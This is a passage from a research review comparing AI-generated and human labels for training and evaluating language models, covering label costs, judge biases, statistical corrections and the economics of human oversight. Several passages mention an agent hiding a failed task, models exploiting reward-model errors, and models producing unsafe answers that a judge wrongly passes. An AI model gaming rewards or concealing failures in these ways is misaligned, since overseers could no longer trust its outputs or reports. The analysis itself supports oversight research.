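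Methods for reducing sampling have had little testing on tasks in which the model interacts with an environment. Of the 29 methods in Gholipour and colleagues' survey that reduced the samples or training needed, only six used such tasks. Early stopping works especially badly when the important action comes near the end. For example, an agent that has failed at a task may report the failure honestly or hide it, and stopping the attempt early leaves no record of which it would have done.

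Asynchronous training also makes long attempts staler than short ones, because the trainer keeps updating the model while they run, as *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) points out. Limits on staleness and time therefore tend to remove the longest attempts, which may be the ones a safety researcher most needs. *Miles v0.1* reports how many groups it drops for each reason at every step, so its users can notice the loss. Speculative decoding doesn't have this problem, as long as it preserves the model's probabilities exactly.

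Restarting from the middle of a task could save more. *SPROUT* (2026) describes a system that saves an agent's environment and context between turns, then explores different continuations from any saved point. If the critical decision comes after 90% of a 130,000-token attempt, 64 continuations from just before it would need about 830,000 new tokens, compared with 8.3 million for 64 complete attempts. However, the saved situation came from an earlier model, and the current one might never reach it. Researchers who use this shortcut still need some complete attempts to check that the model reaches the situations they train it on.

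## Experiments comparing AI labels with human labels

A model judge can score all 8,000 responses in a training step, which people cannot do. Since 2022, researchers have been testing whether these labels are also good enough to train on. For ordinary conversation and summaries, AI labels have been nearly as good as quick human ones, at a small fraction of the price. Fewer experiments cover judgements that take an expert several minutes, and AI judges have done much worse in the best-documented one.

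### Constitutional AI

The use of AI labels began with judgments of harm. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an Anthropic assistant with 52 billion parameters on human and AI comparisons. People supplied 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness. A model supplied all 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness, 57% of the combined total, applying one of 16 written principles each time.

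Crowdworkers then compared the finished assistants. At a given level of helpfulness, they judged the assistant trained with AI harmlessness labels less harmful than one trained entirely on human labels. But the human and AI labellers had followed different instructions. Anthropic had asked the human labellers only to choose the more harmless reply, which probably led them to favour evasive ones. In the final test, it told workers to prefer replies that explained their objections, so they marked down the assistant trained on human labels for evasiveness that its training had probably rewarded. That assistant also started reinforcement learning from a plain pretrained model, whereas the other started from a model already trained on revised answers.

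The result is weak evidence that AI labels are better, but it shows one way they are cheaper. When a developer changes its mind about what counts as a good refusal, it can rewrite a principle and have the model relabel everything. Human labels collected under the old instructions lose much of their value. Bai and colleagues list this faster revision among their reasons for developing the method.

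### AlpacaFarm

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) measured price, agreement and the effect on the trained model. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters wrote pairs of replies to 10,000 instructions, and crowdworkers picked the better reply in each pair. The labels cost $3,000, or 30 cents each. Median pay was $21 an hour, so a worker spent about 50 seconds on each comparison.

The AI labels came from OpenAI models. GPT-4 agreed with the majority vote of three human workers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another worker. A pool of 13 simulated annotators, which used various models and prompts, also agreed with the majority 65% of the time. The pool cost $12 per 1,000 comparisons, compared with $300 for human workers.

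Equal agreement did not produce equal models. Human evaluators compared each trained model with Davinci003, an older OpenAI model:

| Training | How often people preferred it to Davinci003 |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 44% |
| Reinforcement learning with GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| Reinforcement learning with human labels | 55% |

GPT-4's labels produced a little over half the improvement that human labels did. Similar figures have a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so a 5-point gap is suggestive but not conclusive.

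For most methods, training took less than two hours on eight A100 chips, which would cost under $19 at DeepScaleR's reported price of $1.18 per chip-hour. The human labels cost more than 150 times as much. A small academic project with this budget could save far more by replacing its human labels than by speeding up its training code.

### The Google comparison

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran the cleanest of the early comparisons. They used Google's PaLM 2 models and trained one model on human labels and another on AI labels for each of three tasks. The human labels came from existing OpenAI and Anthropic datasets. The AI labels came from the largest PaLM 2 model, which worked as follows:

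1. The judge reads the instructions, the text and two candidate responses. It usually writes out some reasoning.
2. The researchers read off the probability that the judge's next token is "1" or "2".
3. They repeat this with the responses in the opposite order, because the order can influence the choice.
4. They average the two results and use the average as the label.

The table gives the judge's best agreement with human labels on each task, followed by human evaluations of the trained models. The baseline is the model before reinforcement learning.

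| Task | Judge's agreement with human labels | Model trained on AI labels | Model trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | preferred to baseline 71% of the time | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue | 69.1% | preferred to baseline 63% of the time | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 88% of replies harmless | 76% (baseline 64%) |

When evaluators compared the models directly, they chose the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. On harmlessness, the model trained on AI labels did better by a statistically significant margin.

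The 78.0% is less impressive than it looks. Lee and colleagues compare it with agreement of 73% to 77% among human annotators, but they tested the judge only on summaries for which people had expressed a strong preference, while the human range probably includes cases where the preference was weaker.

Agreement was also a poor guide to the quality of the trained model. Reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately on every task, by as much as 8 points for helpful dialogue, yet the final models were as good or better. A much smaller judge agreed with people on only 62.7% of summaries, but the model trained on its labels still beat the baseline 68% of the time. In another test, labels with two points higher agreement led to summaries that people preferred 59% of the time, even though the reward model was less accurate. Because the agreement rate alone doesn't show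 what a more accurate label is worth, a buyer has to train a model and have people evaluate it.

The prices in this study are estimates. For an AI label, Lee and colleagues assumed 830 tokens of input and 61 tokens of reasoning, doubled both to cover the two orders, and applied GPT-4's list price:

**2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 ≈ $0.06**

A human label would cost an estimated $0.67, based on the list price of Google's labelling service for 304 words. Nobody paid either price, because the experiment used PaLM 2 for its AI labels and human labels that already existed. At these rates, Anthropic's 182,831 harmlessness labels would have cost about $122,000 with human labellers and $11,000 with a model.

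Lee and colleagues also tried omitting the reward model. In this version, the judge rates every new response from 1 to 10 during training, and the score is the average rating weighted by the judge's probabilities:

**score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)**

When the small judge scored summaries directly, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from the ordinary method 60% of the time. Direct scoring keeps up with the model as it changes, so there is no outdated reward model to replace. But labelling is then no longer a one-time expense, because each new sample adds to the bill.

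### Prices and results since 2023

The price gap has widened since then. *HRLAIF* (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to label prompts with nine responses each, at ¥0.32 per prompt. Having three people label a pair of responses cost ¥6.3. The paper puts the human cost of a whole prompt at about ¥150, although the 36 pairs from nine responses would cost ¥227 at that rate. On either figure, human labeling cost more than 400 times as much as using the model.

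| Source | Human price per comparison | AI price per comparison | Human price / AI price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | $0.30 | $0.006 to $0.012 | 25 to 50 |
| Lee and colleagues | $0.67 (estimated) | $0.06 (estimated) | 11 |
| *HRLAIF* | ¥6.3 for three labels | about ¥0.01 | over 400 |
| Lambert, 2026 prices | $1 to over $10 | under $0.01 | over 100 |

The human prices in these rows are not directly comparable because they cover different amounts of work. A worker who spends 50 seconds comparing two short replies is doing a different task from one who earns $10 for a comparison.

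In *HRLAIF*, basic AI labels were significantly less accurate for problem-solving than for open-ended questions. A revised procedure raised overall accuracy by 9.75% for only ¥0.03 more per prompt. The paper calls this "hybrid" labelling, although a model still produced the labels. Better procedures can therefore improve AI labels at almost no extra cost, at least where the first attempt was crude.

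Later assessments have confirmed the early results only within limits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a review, still concludes that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summaries and dialogue. Lambert notes that claims that AI feedback can completely replace human feedback hold especially when researchers test only on chat, and that the wider pattern is unsettled. Lambert advises starting with AI feedback and expecting to add human feedback as a project grows. Lee and colleagues claimed less for their method than their paper's title might suggest, since they would still treat labels from trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

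### Biases that averaging cannot remove

Lambert describes AI preference data as low-noise and high-bias, meaning that an AI judge tends to give the same answer when asked the same question again, but also tends to repeat its mistakes. Dubois and colleagues measured the noise by collecting several judgements of each pair and checking how often another judgement differed from the majority. Human judgements differed 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4.

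Extra votes from workers can reduce noise. Suppose each worker has an independent 74% chance of choosing the reply that most people prefer, and every pair is equally hard. A worker would then agree with the majority of three others about 66% of the time, as in the experiment. The majority of three would choose the preferred reply 83% of the time, and the majority of five would choose it 89% of the time. At 30 cents each, five votes cost $1.50. More votes from GPT-4 would be cheaper but would mostly repeat the label it had already given.

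Buying more judgements from a model can make its labels worse. Lee and colleagues had a model reason through each pair of summaries 16 times and averaged the results. The model's agreement with people fell from 78.0% to 72.8% at the most random setting, possibly because randomness produced poorer reasoning. Bai and colleagues had found a small improvement from averaging five lines of reasoning, so the effect depends on the model and method.

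One of the best-known biases in AI labels is towards long answers, and people share it. Both crowdworkers and simulated annotators in *AlpacaFarm* preferred longer replies. In the Google experiment, reinforcement learning increased the average summary from 132 characters to 164 with AI labels and 161 with human labels. After Lee and colleagues adjusted for length, the success rates against the baseline fell from 71% to 59% for AI labels and from 73% to 61% for human labels. Length therefore accounted for more than half of the margin above 50% in both cases, and switching from one kind of label to the other would not have fixed this.

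A different danger arises when the same model supplies both the training labels and the final evaluation. As Dubois and colleagues trained harder against a reward model built from human labels, people rated the results higher at first and then lower. This is over-optimization, in which the model exploits errors in the reward model. When GPT-4 both labelled the data and judged the results, the ratings did not decline. GPT-4 also rated choosing the best of 1,024 samples far above reinforcement learning, while people preferred reinforcement learning.

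Dubois and colleagues suspect that noise in the human labels made the human-trained reward model easier to exploit. That may be part of the explanation, but an evaluator that shares the labeller's mistakes would also fail to detect when a model exploits them, and this experiment cannot separate the two causes. Anyone who trains with an AI judge needs an evaluation from a different source, and human labour is worth paying for in that evaluation.

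AI judges may favour models related to themselves. The simulated annotators, all OpenAI models, preferred GPT-4's replies to Davinci003's 79% of the time, compared with 70% for people. For ChatGPT, the figures were 61% and 53%. But a simple preference for OpenAI's style does not explain the pattern, because Davinci003 is also an OpenAI model, and the annotators were harsher than people on Davinci001, which OpenAI made too.

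Models have also learned to satisfy AI labels in undesirable ways. When Bai and colleagues trained their assistant for too long, it became harsh or added stock phrases of reassurance to its answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. Lee and colleagues found a similar problem with both AI and human labels. Some summaries ended in superfluous full stops and spaces, which the researchers removed before showing the summaries to evaluators.

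### Specific checks and false passes

Splitting a judgement into specific checks may help judges do better. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests how AI systems that act in the physical world recognise and respond to risks. Two experts and several model judges checked whether each of 400 responses identified the source of the risk, chose a suitable next action and, where relevant, asked the right question or set the right constraints. A response passed only if it met every applicable check.

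The study compares judges with the experts' consensus using Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, matters when most responses pass or most fail. If two judges each pass 90% of responses at random, they agree 82% of the time, but their kappa is zero. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest kappa of the model judges. On responses to a sequence of events, it passed 5.9% of those that should have failed (its false positive rate). That part of the sample had only 100 responses, so the rate reflects at most five mistakes.

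Even this low rate could distort training. Suppose a model responds safely in only 10% of attempts, and the judge passes all of the safe responses and 5.9% of the unsafe ones. About 15.3% of attempts would then pass, and more than a third of those that pass would be unsafe. Reinforcement learning would reward both kinds equally. The problem shrinks as safe attempts become more common, unless the model learns to produce the unsafe responses that the judge wrongly passes.

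### Judging safety research

Choosing between research proposals is harder because no checklist settles which one is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could predict the choices of experienced AI safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. The benchmark contains 92 pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart.

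Anthropic's Fable 5 matched the researchers' choices most often, on 60% of pairs, while the lowest-scoring model matched them on about 41%. Human experts would match an estimated 77%, based on how often other researchers' scores implied the same choice on 85 of the pairs.

With only 92 pairs, someone guessing at random would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so Fable 5 is barely above chance. Baig and colleagues also tested 19 models. If all of them had been guessing independently, there would have been a 38% chance of at least one scoring above that range. The true uncertainty is greater, because the 92 pairs draw on only 50 proposals, and one proposal can appear in up to ten pairs.

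Fable 5 may nevertheless have some real ability. Its score rose from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the most. When the model scored one proposal at a time, its score also rose 12 points, from 46% to 58%. None of the other four models that Baig and colleagues tested this way improved in both formats.

Some of the models' failures occurred because they focused on how well a proposal answered the original question, even when given the researchers' instructions not to. When both proposals addressed the same question, the models cited this factor in 42% of their explanations. Removing the question improved accuracy on the 18 pairs of this kind by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs.

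The models also did worse on these pairs than on pairs that addressed different questions. A judge that fails this way may have learned to look for the wrong thing, which could be easier to correct than a complete lack of judgement, but eighteen pairs are too few to be sure.

None of the other 18 models, including those released after Fable 5, scored clearly above chance. A score below 50% can easily be noise in such a small sample, but it could also come from a shared bias like the one towards answering the question.

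A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the comparison showed neither people nor models at their best. People spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. The researchers had also discussed their disagreements with a colleague, which the models did not get to do. These objections are reasons to doubt the exact size of the 17-point gap, but not reasons to think that a quick model judgement that uses few tokens can replace an expert's today.

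A larger test could use *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, with reviewers' scores for soundness. A sample of that size would reduce the margin of error from about 10 points to 3. However, soundness is narrower than the overall merit that *TASTE* measures, since a proposal can be methodologically sound and still not worth doing.

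Even a larger sample would not provide correct answers to check the choices against. Baig and colleagues point out that safety research often involves forecasting the risks of future systems, so evaluating it often has to rely on people's judgement.

### The reliability of human labels

Human disagreement is the natural reply to all of this. If experts cannot agree with each other, a model that disagrees with them may not be wrong. *TASTE* gives unusually detailed figures on the point. They show how often researchers who had seen the same two proposals, but had not discussed them together, preferred the same one:

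| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, experienced researchers agreed barely more often than chance. Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement. Only the judgements that researchers still felt strongly about afterwards, 65 of the 353 comparisons, were clearly better than chance. Requiring a bigger difference between the scores raised agreement further, to the benchmark's 77%. The model's 60% and the experts' 77% therefore apply to the clearest cases, not to a typical choice between two proposals.

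Reliable judgements were also expensive. Four researchers assessed each of the 45 sets of proposals. For every five sets, each researcher spent 90 minutes reading and scoring them and another 60 minutes discussing them. That comes to 90 hours of expert time for 92 usable pairs. At an illustrative wage of $100 an hour, each pair would cost about $98, so the $100 per label that Zhu and Kang assumed is reasonable for judgements like these.

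Crowdworkers disagree less than the safety researchers did, but still often. A worker in *AlpacaFarm* differed from the majority of three others about a third of the time, even though Dubois and colleagues had kept only 16 of 34 applicants after a qualification test. If a worker secretly asks a chatbot, the buyer pays the human price for an AI label.

These figures weaken the case for quick human labels more than the case for careful ones. A 50-second judgement from a crowdworker is about as accurate as one from GPT-4 in 2023 and costs 25 times as much. The remaining advantage of crowdworkers is that their errors differ more from person to person, so a developer can reduce them by collecting more labels. An hour of expert time, with discussion and permission to be unsure, produces labels that no model in *TASTE* could match.

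### Dividing the work

If models handle easy judgements well and people handle hard ones better, a developer might use both. Experiments have tested several ways to combine them.

One way to combine human and AI labels is to divide the work by subject. Bai and colleagues used human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness, and their assistant did well at both. However, they chose this division to suit their research aims and did not test whether a different one would have been cheaper or better.

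The evidence is stronger for dividing the work by stage. Dubois and colleagues compared how training methods ranked under simulated annotators and under human ones. The correlation was 0.98, or 0.94 for only the models they trained themselves. A human evaluation of one model cost $242, and a simulated one would cost about $10. Testing 50 variants of a method would cost $12,100 with people and less than $500 with simulated annotators. A research group could use AI labels to find the best method and pay for human labels only in the final training run and evaluation.

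Simply pooling human and AI labels has not helped. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both kinds of labels for the same task, and the resulting summaries beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. They suggest other arrangements, such as training with AI feedback first and then collecting human labels on the improved model's answers. The 2026 statistical review cites newer work that combines many biased AI labels with a few good human ones and proves under what conditions this recovers people's real preferences.

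Developers can also route each item separately, sending the hard ones to people. The average price per label is then:

**average price = h × human price + (1 − h) × AI price**

where h is the share that goes to people. With invented prices of $10 for a human label and 1 cent for an AI one, sending 20% to people gives an average of $2.01. People account for more than 99% of that, so making the AI labels cheaper would save almost nothing. The saving also depends on which items are hard. If those 20% take people three times as long as the rest, they already account for 43% of an all-human bill, and routing saves 57% of the money instead of 80%.

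Routing needs a way to identify the hard items, and the judge's own confidence is an obvious candidate. Bai and colleagues found that their model's probabilities were reasonably accurate when it chose an answer immediately, but were usually close to 0% or 100% when it reasoned first. They limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60% for training, which improved the results but would not help a router identify the items the judge was likely to get wrong. Systematic bias is even harder to detect from the judge's confidence, because the judge can be both confident and wrong.

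A few expert labels might instead teach the judge what experts value. Baig and colleagues put examples of researchers' preferences into the models' prompts, which improved some models but not others. The models' explanations often relied on crude patterns, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Written instructions alone sometimes worked just as well, and they cost much less than collecting examples.

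Models can also help people find errors, with people making the final decision. In the correction of the BIRD database questions, o3 caught only about a quarter of the errors that people found. At that rate, o3 would flag about 370 of the roughly 1,530 faulty examples, and a team that reviewed only those would miss more than 1,100 errors. The flags could help the team fix obvious mistakes quickly, but it would still have to pay experts to read the rest.

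False alarms also limit the savings. Bai and colleagues found that their model's criticisms of its own answers were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or exaggerated. The revised answers were still generally less harmful, so a flawed critic could be useful when another model did the rewriting. But human reviewers are paid for the time they spend rejecting bad criticisms, so a critic that assists them saves money only if the errors it finds are worth more than that time.

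## When cheap labels replace human judgement and when they raise demand for it

AI labels already cost less than a hundredth as much as human labels, and the gap has been widening. The effect on careful human oversight depends on how developers use the two together. If AI labels do the same job as human ones, developers choose whichever gives more quality per dollar, and they stop paying for careful human review once AI labels are cheap enough. But if people calibrate and audit the AI labels, cheaper AI labels lead developers to train more, which gives people more to check.

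### Substitution and scale

Economists have a standard model for this kind of question, which they usually apply to workers and machines. Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, sets it out for a firm that combines two inputs. Here the inputs are careful human labels and AI labels, and the product is a useful training signal. When AI labels get cheaper, the developer replaces some human labels with them (the substitution effect). But the training signal as a whole also gets cheaper, so the developer wants more of it, including more human labels (the scale effect). For a small change in price, the net result is:

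**% change in human labels / % change in AI price = a × (σ − η)**

Here a is the share of the spending that goes to AI labels, σ measures how readily the developer can swap one kind of label for the other, and η measures how strongly demand for training signal responds to its cost. Suppose a is 20% and the price of AI labels falls by 10%. If σ is 2 and η is 0.5, the developer buys 3% fewer human labels. If σ is 0.5 and η is 2, it buys 3% more.

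If σ, the elasticity of substitution between human judgement and AI labels, is infinite, the developer buys only whichever is better value. If σ is zero, the developer needs the two in fixed proportions, such as ten human checks for every thousand AI labels, so cheaper AI can only increase the demand for people.

AI prices have fallen by much more than 10%, so the next table shows the effects of a hundredfold fall. It assumes that σ and η stay constant and that human labels start at 80% of spending. All the values are invented.

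| σ | η | Human labels bought | Human share of spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | fall by 99% | 4% |
| 2 | 3 | rise 21-fold | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | fall by 8% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 2 | rise by 81% | 98% |

People's share of label spending doesn't show whether they are doing more or less labelling. Whether the share rises or falls depends on how σ compares with 1, whereas whether the number of human labels rises or falls depends on how σ compares with η. People could go from 80% of a label budget to 4% while doing 21 times as much labelling.

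In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) give a reason to expect better automated labels to make human auditing more valuable. In their model, the qualities of separate tasks multiply, so one bad task spoils the whole product. Suppose a training run's value is the quality of its labels times the quality of its audit. If label quality is 0.5, improving the audit from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 0.10 to the run's value. If AI raises label quality to 0.9, the same improvement adds 0.18. People who no longer label also have more time to audit. However, Gans and Goldfarb find that a firm may have to automate several tasks together or not at all, even when the machines improve smoothly, so steady demand for auditors is weak evidence that demand will last.

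Human checking can also be valuable without anyone paying for it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which automation keeps getting cheaper but verification is limited by human time. Reliable ground truth becomes more valuable, yet firms find it profitable to deploy unverified systems because others bear part of the risk. Catalini and colleagues also worry that there will be too few future experts, because automating junior work removes the practice through which people learn to check senior work. Much of this follows from their assumption that verification can't speed up the way automation does. Tools that help people check faster would weaken that assumption.

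### Why more AI labels cannot remove a shared error

How well AI labels can substitute for human ones depends on the kind of mistakes they make. Suppose a developer wants to know how often its model answers safely. A common measure of the likely error in such an estimate is:

**mean squared error = bias² + variance / number of labels**

More labels shrink only the second term. The bias is the same with a hundred labels or a million.

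When estimating a yes-or-no rate near one half, each label has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so an estimate from 100 unbiased human labels has a mean squared error of 0.25 / 100 = 0.0025. An estimate from unlimited AI labels with a bias of five percentage points has the same error, 0.05² = 0.0025, because adding labels doesn't reduce the bias. More than 100 human labels therefore give a more accurate estimate, however much is spent on the same AI labels.

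The comparison is very sensitive to the bias, though. Matching an AI judge with a ten-point bias takes only 25 human labels, which cost $2,500 at $100 per label. Matching one with a one-point bias takes 2,500 labels, which cost $250,000. Halving a judge's bias quadruples the number of human labels needed to match it. Human labels can also be biased, as crowdworkers' preference for long answers shows.

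*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for where the bias comes from:

**measured rate = true rate × share of good answers passed + (1 − true rate) × share of bad answers passed**

Suppose a hypothetical judge labels 90% of safe answers and 20% of unsafe answers as safe. If half of a model's answers are safe, the judge would label 55% of all its answers safe. With 10,000 labels, the 95% confidence interval would run from 54% to 56%, which excludes the true rate of 50%. More labels from the same judge would narrow the interval but leave it centered on 55%.

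The bias also changes with the model under test. The same judge would rate a model that is safe 20% of the time as 34% safe and one that is safe 80% of the time as 76% safe, shrinking a 60-point difference to 42. This assumes the judge has the same error rates for both models, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that these rates may differ between models, which would make comparisons even less reliable.

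### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

A developer that has both kinds of label doesn't have to choose between them. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a way to combine them in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). An AI judge scores a large set of responses, people label a small random sample, and the AI judge scores that sample too. The version in *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, λ, that controls how much the AI scores count:

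**estimate = human average + λ × (AI average on the large set − AI average on the human sample)**

Suppose people pass 51 of 100 responses and the AI judge passes 57 of the same 100, but only 55% of the large set. The sample apparently contained slightly too many good answers, so with λ at 1, the estimate falls by the same two points, from 51% to 49%. The judge's tendency to pass more answers than people do doesn't bias the estimate, because it raises both of the judge's averages by the same expected amount and cancels out. With λ at 0, the estimate uses only the human labels and stays at 51%.

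The gain depends on r, the correlation between the human and AI scores. With the best λ and unlimited AI labels, each human label is worth 1/(1 − r²) ordinary ones:

| Correlation r | Effective human sample | Human labels needed instead of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 times larger | 75 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 times larger | 51 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 times larger | 19 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 times larger | 10 |

The invented judge has a correlation of 0.70 with the truth when the model is safe half the time. It was no better than 100 human labels on its own, but used as a correction it makes those 100 worth about 200. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction r². It also shows that the remaining 1 − r² is a fundamental limit on how much such predictions can help estimate an average.

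Both of Hamermesh's effects apply to this method. At r = 0.9, the substitution effect means a developer needs 81% fewer human labels for a measurement of the same precision. The developer buys more human labels in total only if it takes more than 5.3 times as many such measurements or requires correspondingly more precision. Each measurement still needs some human labels as long as the judge is imperfect, because the developer needs them to correct the judge's errors.

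For comparisons between two systems, the relevant correlation is between the *differences* in their human scores and the *differences* in their AI scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses this correlation to rank automatic measures of translation quality by the share of human work each one saves. Even a measure that tends to disagree with people can help, because consistent disagreement is informative and λ can be negative.

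Developers can save more by choosing which tasks get human labels. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) presents a method that learns which tasks have the least reliable predictions and assigns them more human labels. It matched the error of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer human labels in one setting, but only 4.5% fewer in another.

The method is less reliable with very small human samples because the developer has to estimate the best λ from them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that the method can then do worse than human labels alone, and its software requires at least 15 human labels.

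A more serious limitation for post-training is that prediction-powered inference corrects only averages. Reinforcement learning rewards individual responses, and a developer who knows that a judge is five points too generous still doesn't know which answers it wrongly passed. The correction also applies only to responses like those in the human-labelled sample. After training against the judge, the model may produce more of the answers that the judge wrongly passes, so the developer needs a new human-labelled sample. Developers can use the method to detect that training has gone wrong and estimate by how much, but fixing the reward takes other work.

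### When the judge is no better than the model

The correlations in the table are hardest to reach where developers most want them, in testing a new model that may be better than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that in this situation AI labels can at best double the effective human sample. The theorem has four main assumptions:

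- Both the true score and the judge's score are yes or no.
- The human-labelled responses are an independent random sample.
- The method of combining the labels is unbiased.
- The judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it evaluates.

Under these assumptions, r² cannot exceed 0.5, so 1/(1 − r²) cannot exceed 2. The last assumption is very restrictive. If a model answers correctly 90% of the time, a judge that passes every answer without reading it is also right 90% of the time. A judge that does read the answers and is 90% accurate may be more informative, but it still makes at least as many mistakes as the model, and those mistakes obscure the few errors it is supposed to find.

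Suppose this judge catches every wrong answer but also rejects one in nine correct ones. Half of its rejections are mistakes, yet it increases the effective sample by a factor of 1.8. If it instead catches half the wrong answers and rejects the same number of correct ones, it still has 90% accuracy and no average bias, but the factor is only 1.25. The developer would then need 80 human labels to match the precision of 100 without the judge.

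Agreement can also be high by chance when most answers are right, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Agreement rates therefore can't show how many human labels an AI judge saves, though they are the usual argument for replacing people with AI judges.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible gains on two benchmarks. For yes-or-no scores, the factor stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its final answers raised the factor a little, to slightly above two for one moderately weaker model.

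The most important way around the limit is to find tasks that are easier to judge than to do. In an extension of the theorem, a judge that makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model can multiply the effective sample size by at most 2/ε under prediction-powered inference. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes, the maximum is a factor of 20. A program that runs unit tests can easily be that much more reliable than the model that wrote the code. A specialised evaluator with plenty of training data might be too, and a frontier model can be a good judge of a smaller, cheaper one.

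Dividing the responses into groups and sampling each separately also breaks the theorem's assumptions, but in Dorner and colleagues' tests it rarely gained more than a factor of two at the frontier. A developer could also accept some bias, which may be reasonable for choosing between early experiments but much less so for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

Dorner and colleagues point out that the theorem applies equally to crowdworkers whose majority vote is less accurate than the model. In that case, quick human labels and AI labels are both cheap but biased evidence, and judgement careful enough to correct them is scarce. AI could eliminate the market for quick ratings without reducing the need for careful ones.

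### Paying people to check a reliable machine

Cheap AI labels can also damage human judgement even when companies employ as many people as before. Many labelling companies show workers an AI's answer and ask them to correct it. As the AI improves, a worker who approves everything is right almost every time. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that if pay depends only on accuracy, the pay needed to keep workers attentive grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

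Suppose a worker will check carefully only if doing so raises their expected pay by 50 cents per task, and the AI is wrong once in a thousand tasks. Checking then changes the result so rarely that the bonus for each correct answer has to be $500, and the developer pays it on nearly every task. More complex accuracy-based schemes may cost less, but Yin and colleagues show that they all have the same problem.

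Their solution is to plant errors. If 5% of tasks contain a deliberate mistake and the worker gets $10 for correcting each one, a fully attentive worker again earns an average of 50 cents per task, however often the AI is wrong. The planted errors have to resemble natural ones, or workers will learn to recognise them. Past AI mistakes that people have already corrected are a good source, but a very reliable AI makes few of them.

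What workers see also affects their attention. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, found that people relied too heavily on an AI assistant when it showed its label, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. Combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence was more accurate than using either alone. This is direct evidence that human and AI ratings can complement each other, at least in fact-checking and with a suitable interface.

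### When only some of the benefit is visible

Even if careful oversight is worth its price, the people who control the budget may have little reason to buy it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employees with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Their example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not cover.

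In their model, the best bonus for the measured task is proportional to:

**value of measured work − value of unmeasured work × amount displaced**

The last term is how much unmeasured work the employee gives up for each extra unit of measured work. If every hour of test preparation displaces half an hour of other teaching, and that teaching is worth twice as much per hour, the best bonus is zero. This can hold even when the test measures what it covers perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best when the unmeasured task is essential. Their proof assumes that people will do some good work without a bonus.

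In an AI laboratory, the measured task might be raising benchmark scores and user ratings before the next release. Quick labels contribute to both within weeks. Careful oversight may prevent a failure that nobody would otherwise have noticed until much later, so its successes are hard to see. A post-training manager whose promotion depends on the benchmark will therefore put the next million dollars into quick labels. Cheaper AI labels strengthen this incentive, because the same million buys more visible progress. Spending on quick labels could therefore crowd out careful ones even where careful labels would make the AI labels more valuable.

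This application assumes that the manager has a fixed budget and that the laboratory rewards visible gains more than less visible ones, but neither has to be true. Some researchers care about safety for its own sake, and a public failure can expose neglected oversight. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to give measurable tasks to one person and unmeasurable tasks to another, with strong incentives only for the first person. For a laboratory, that would mean an oversight team with its own budget and no bonus tied to benchmark scores.

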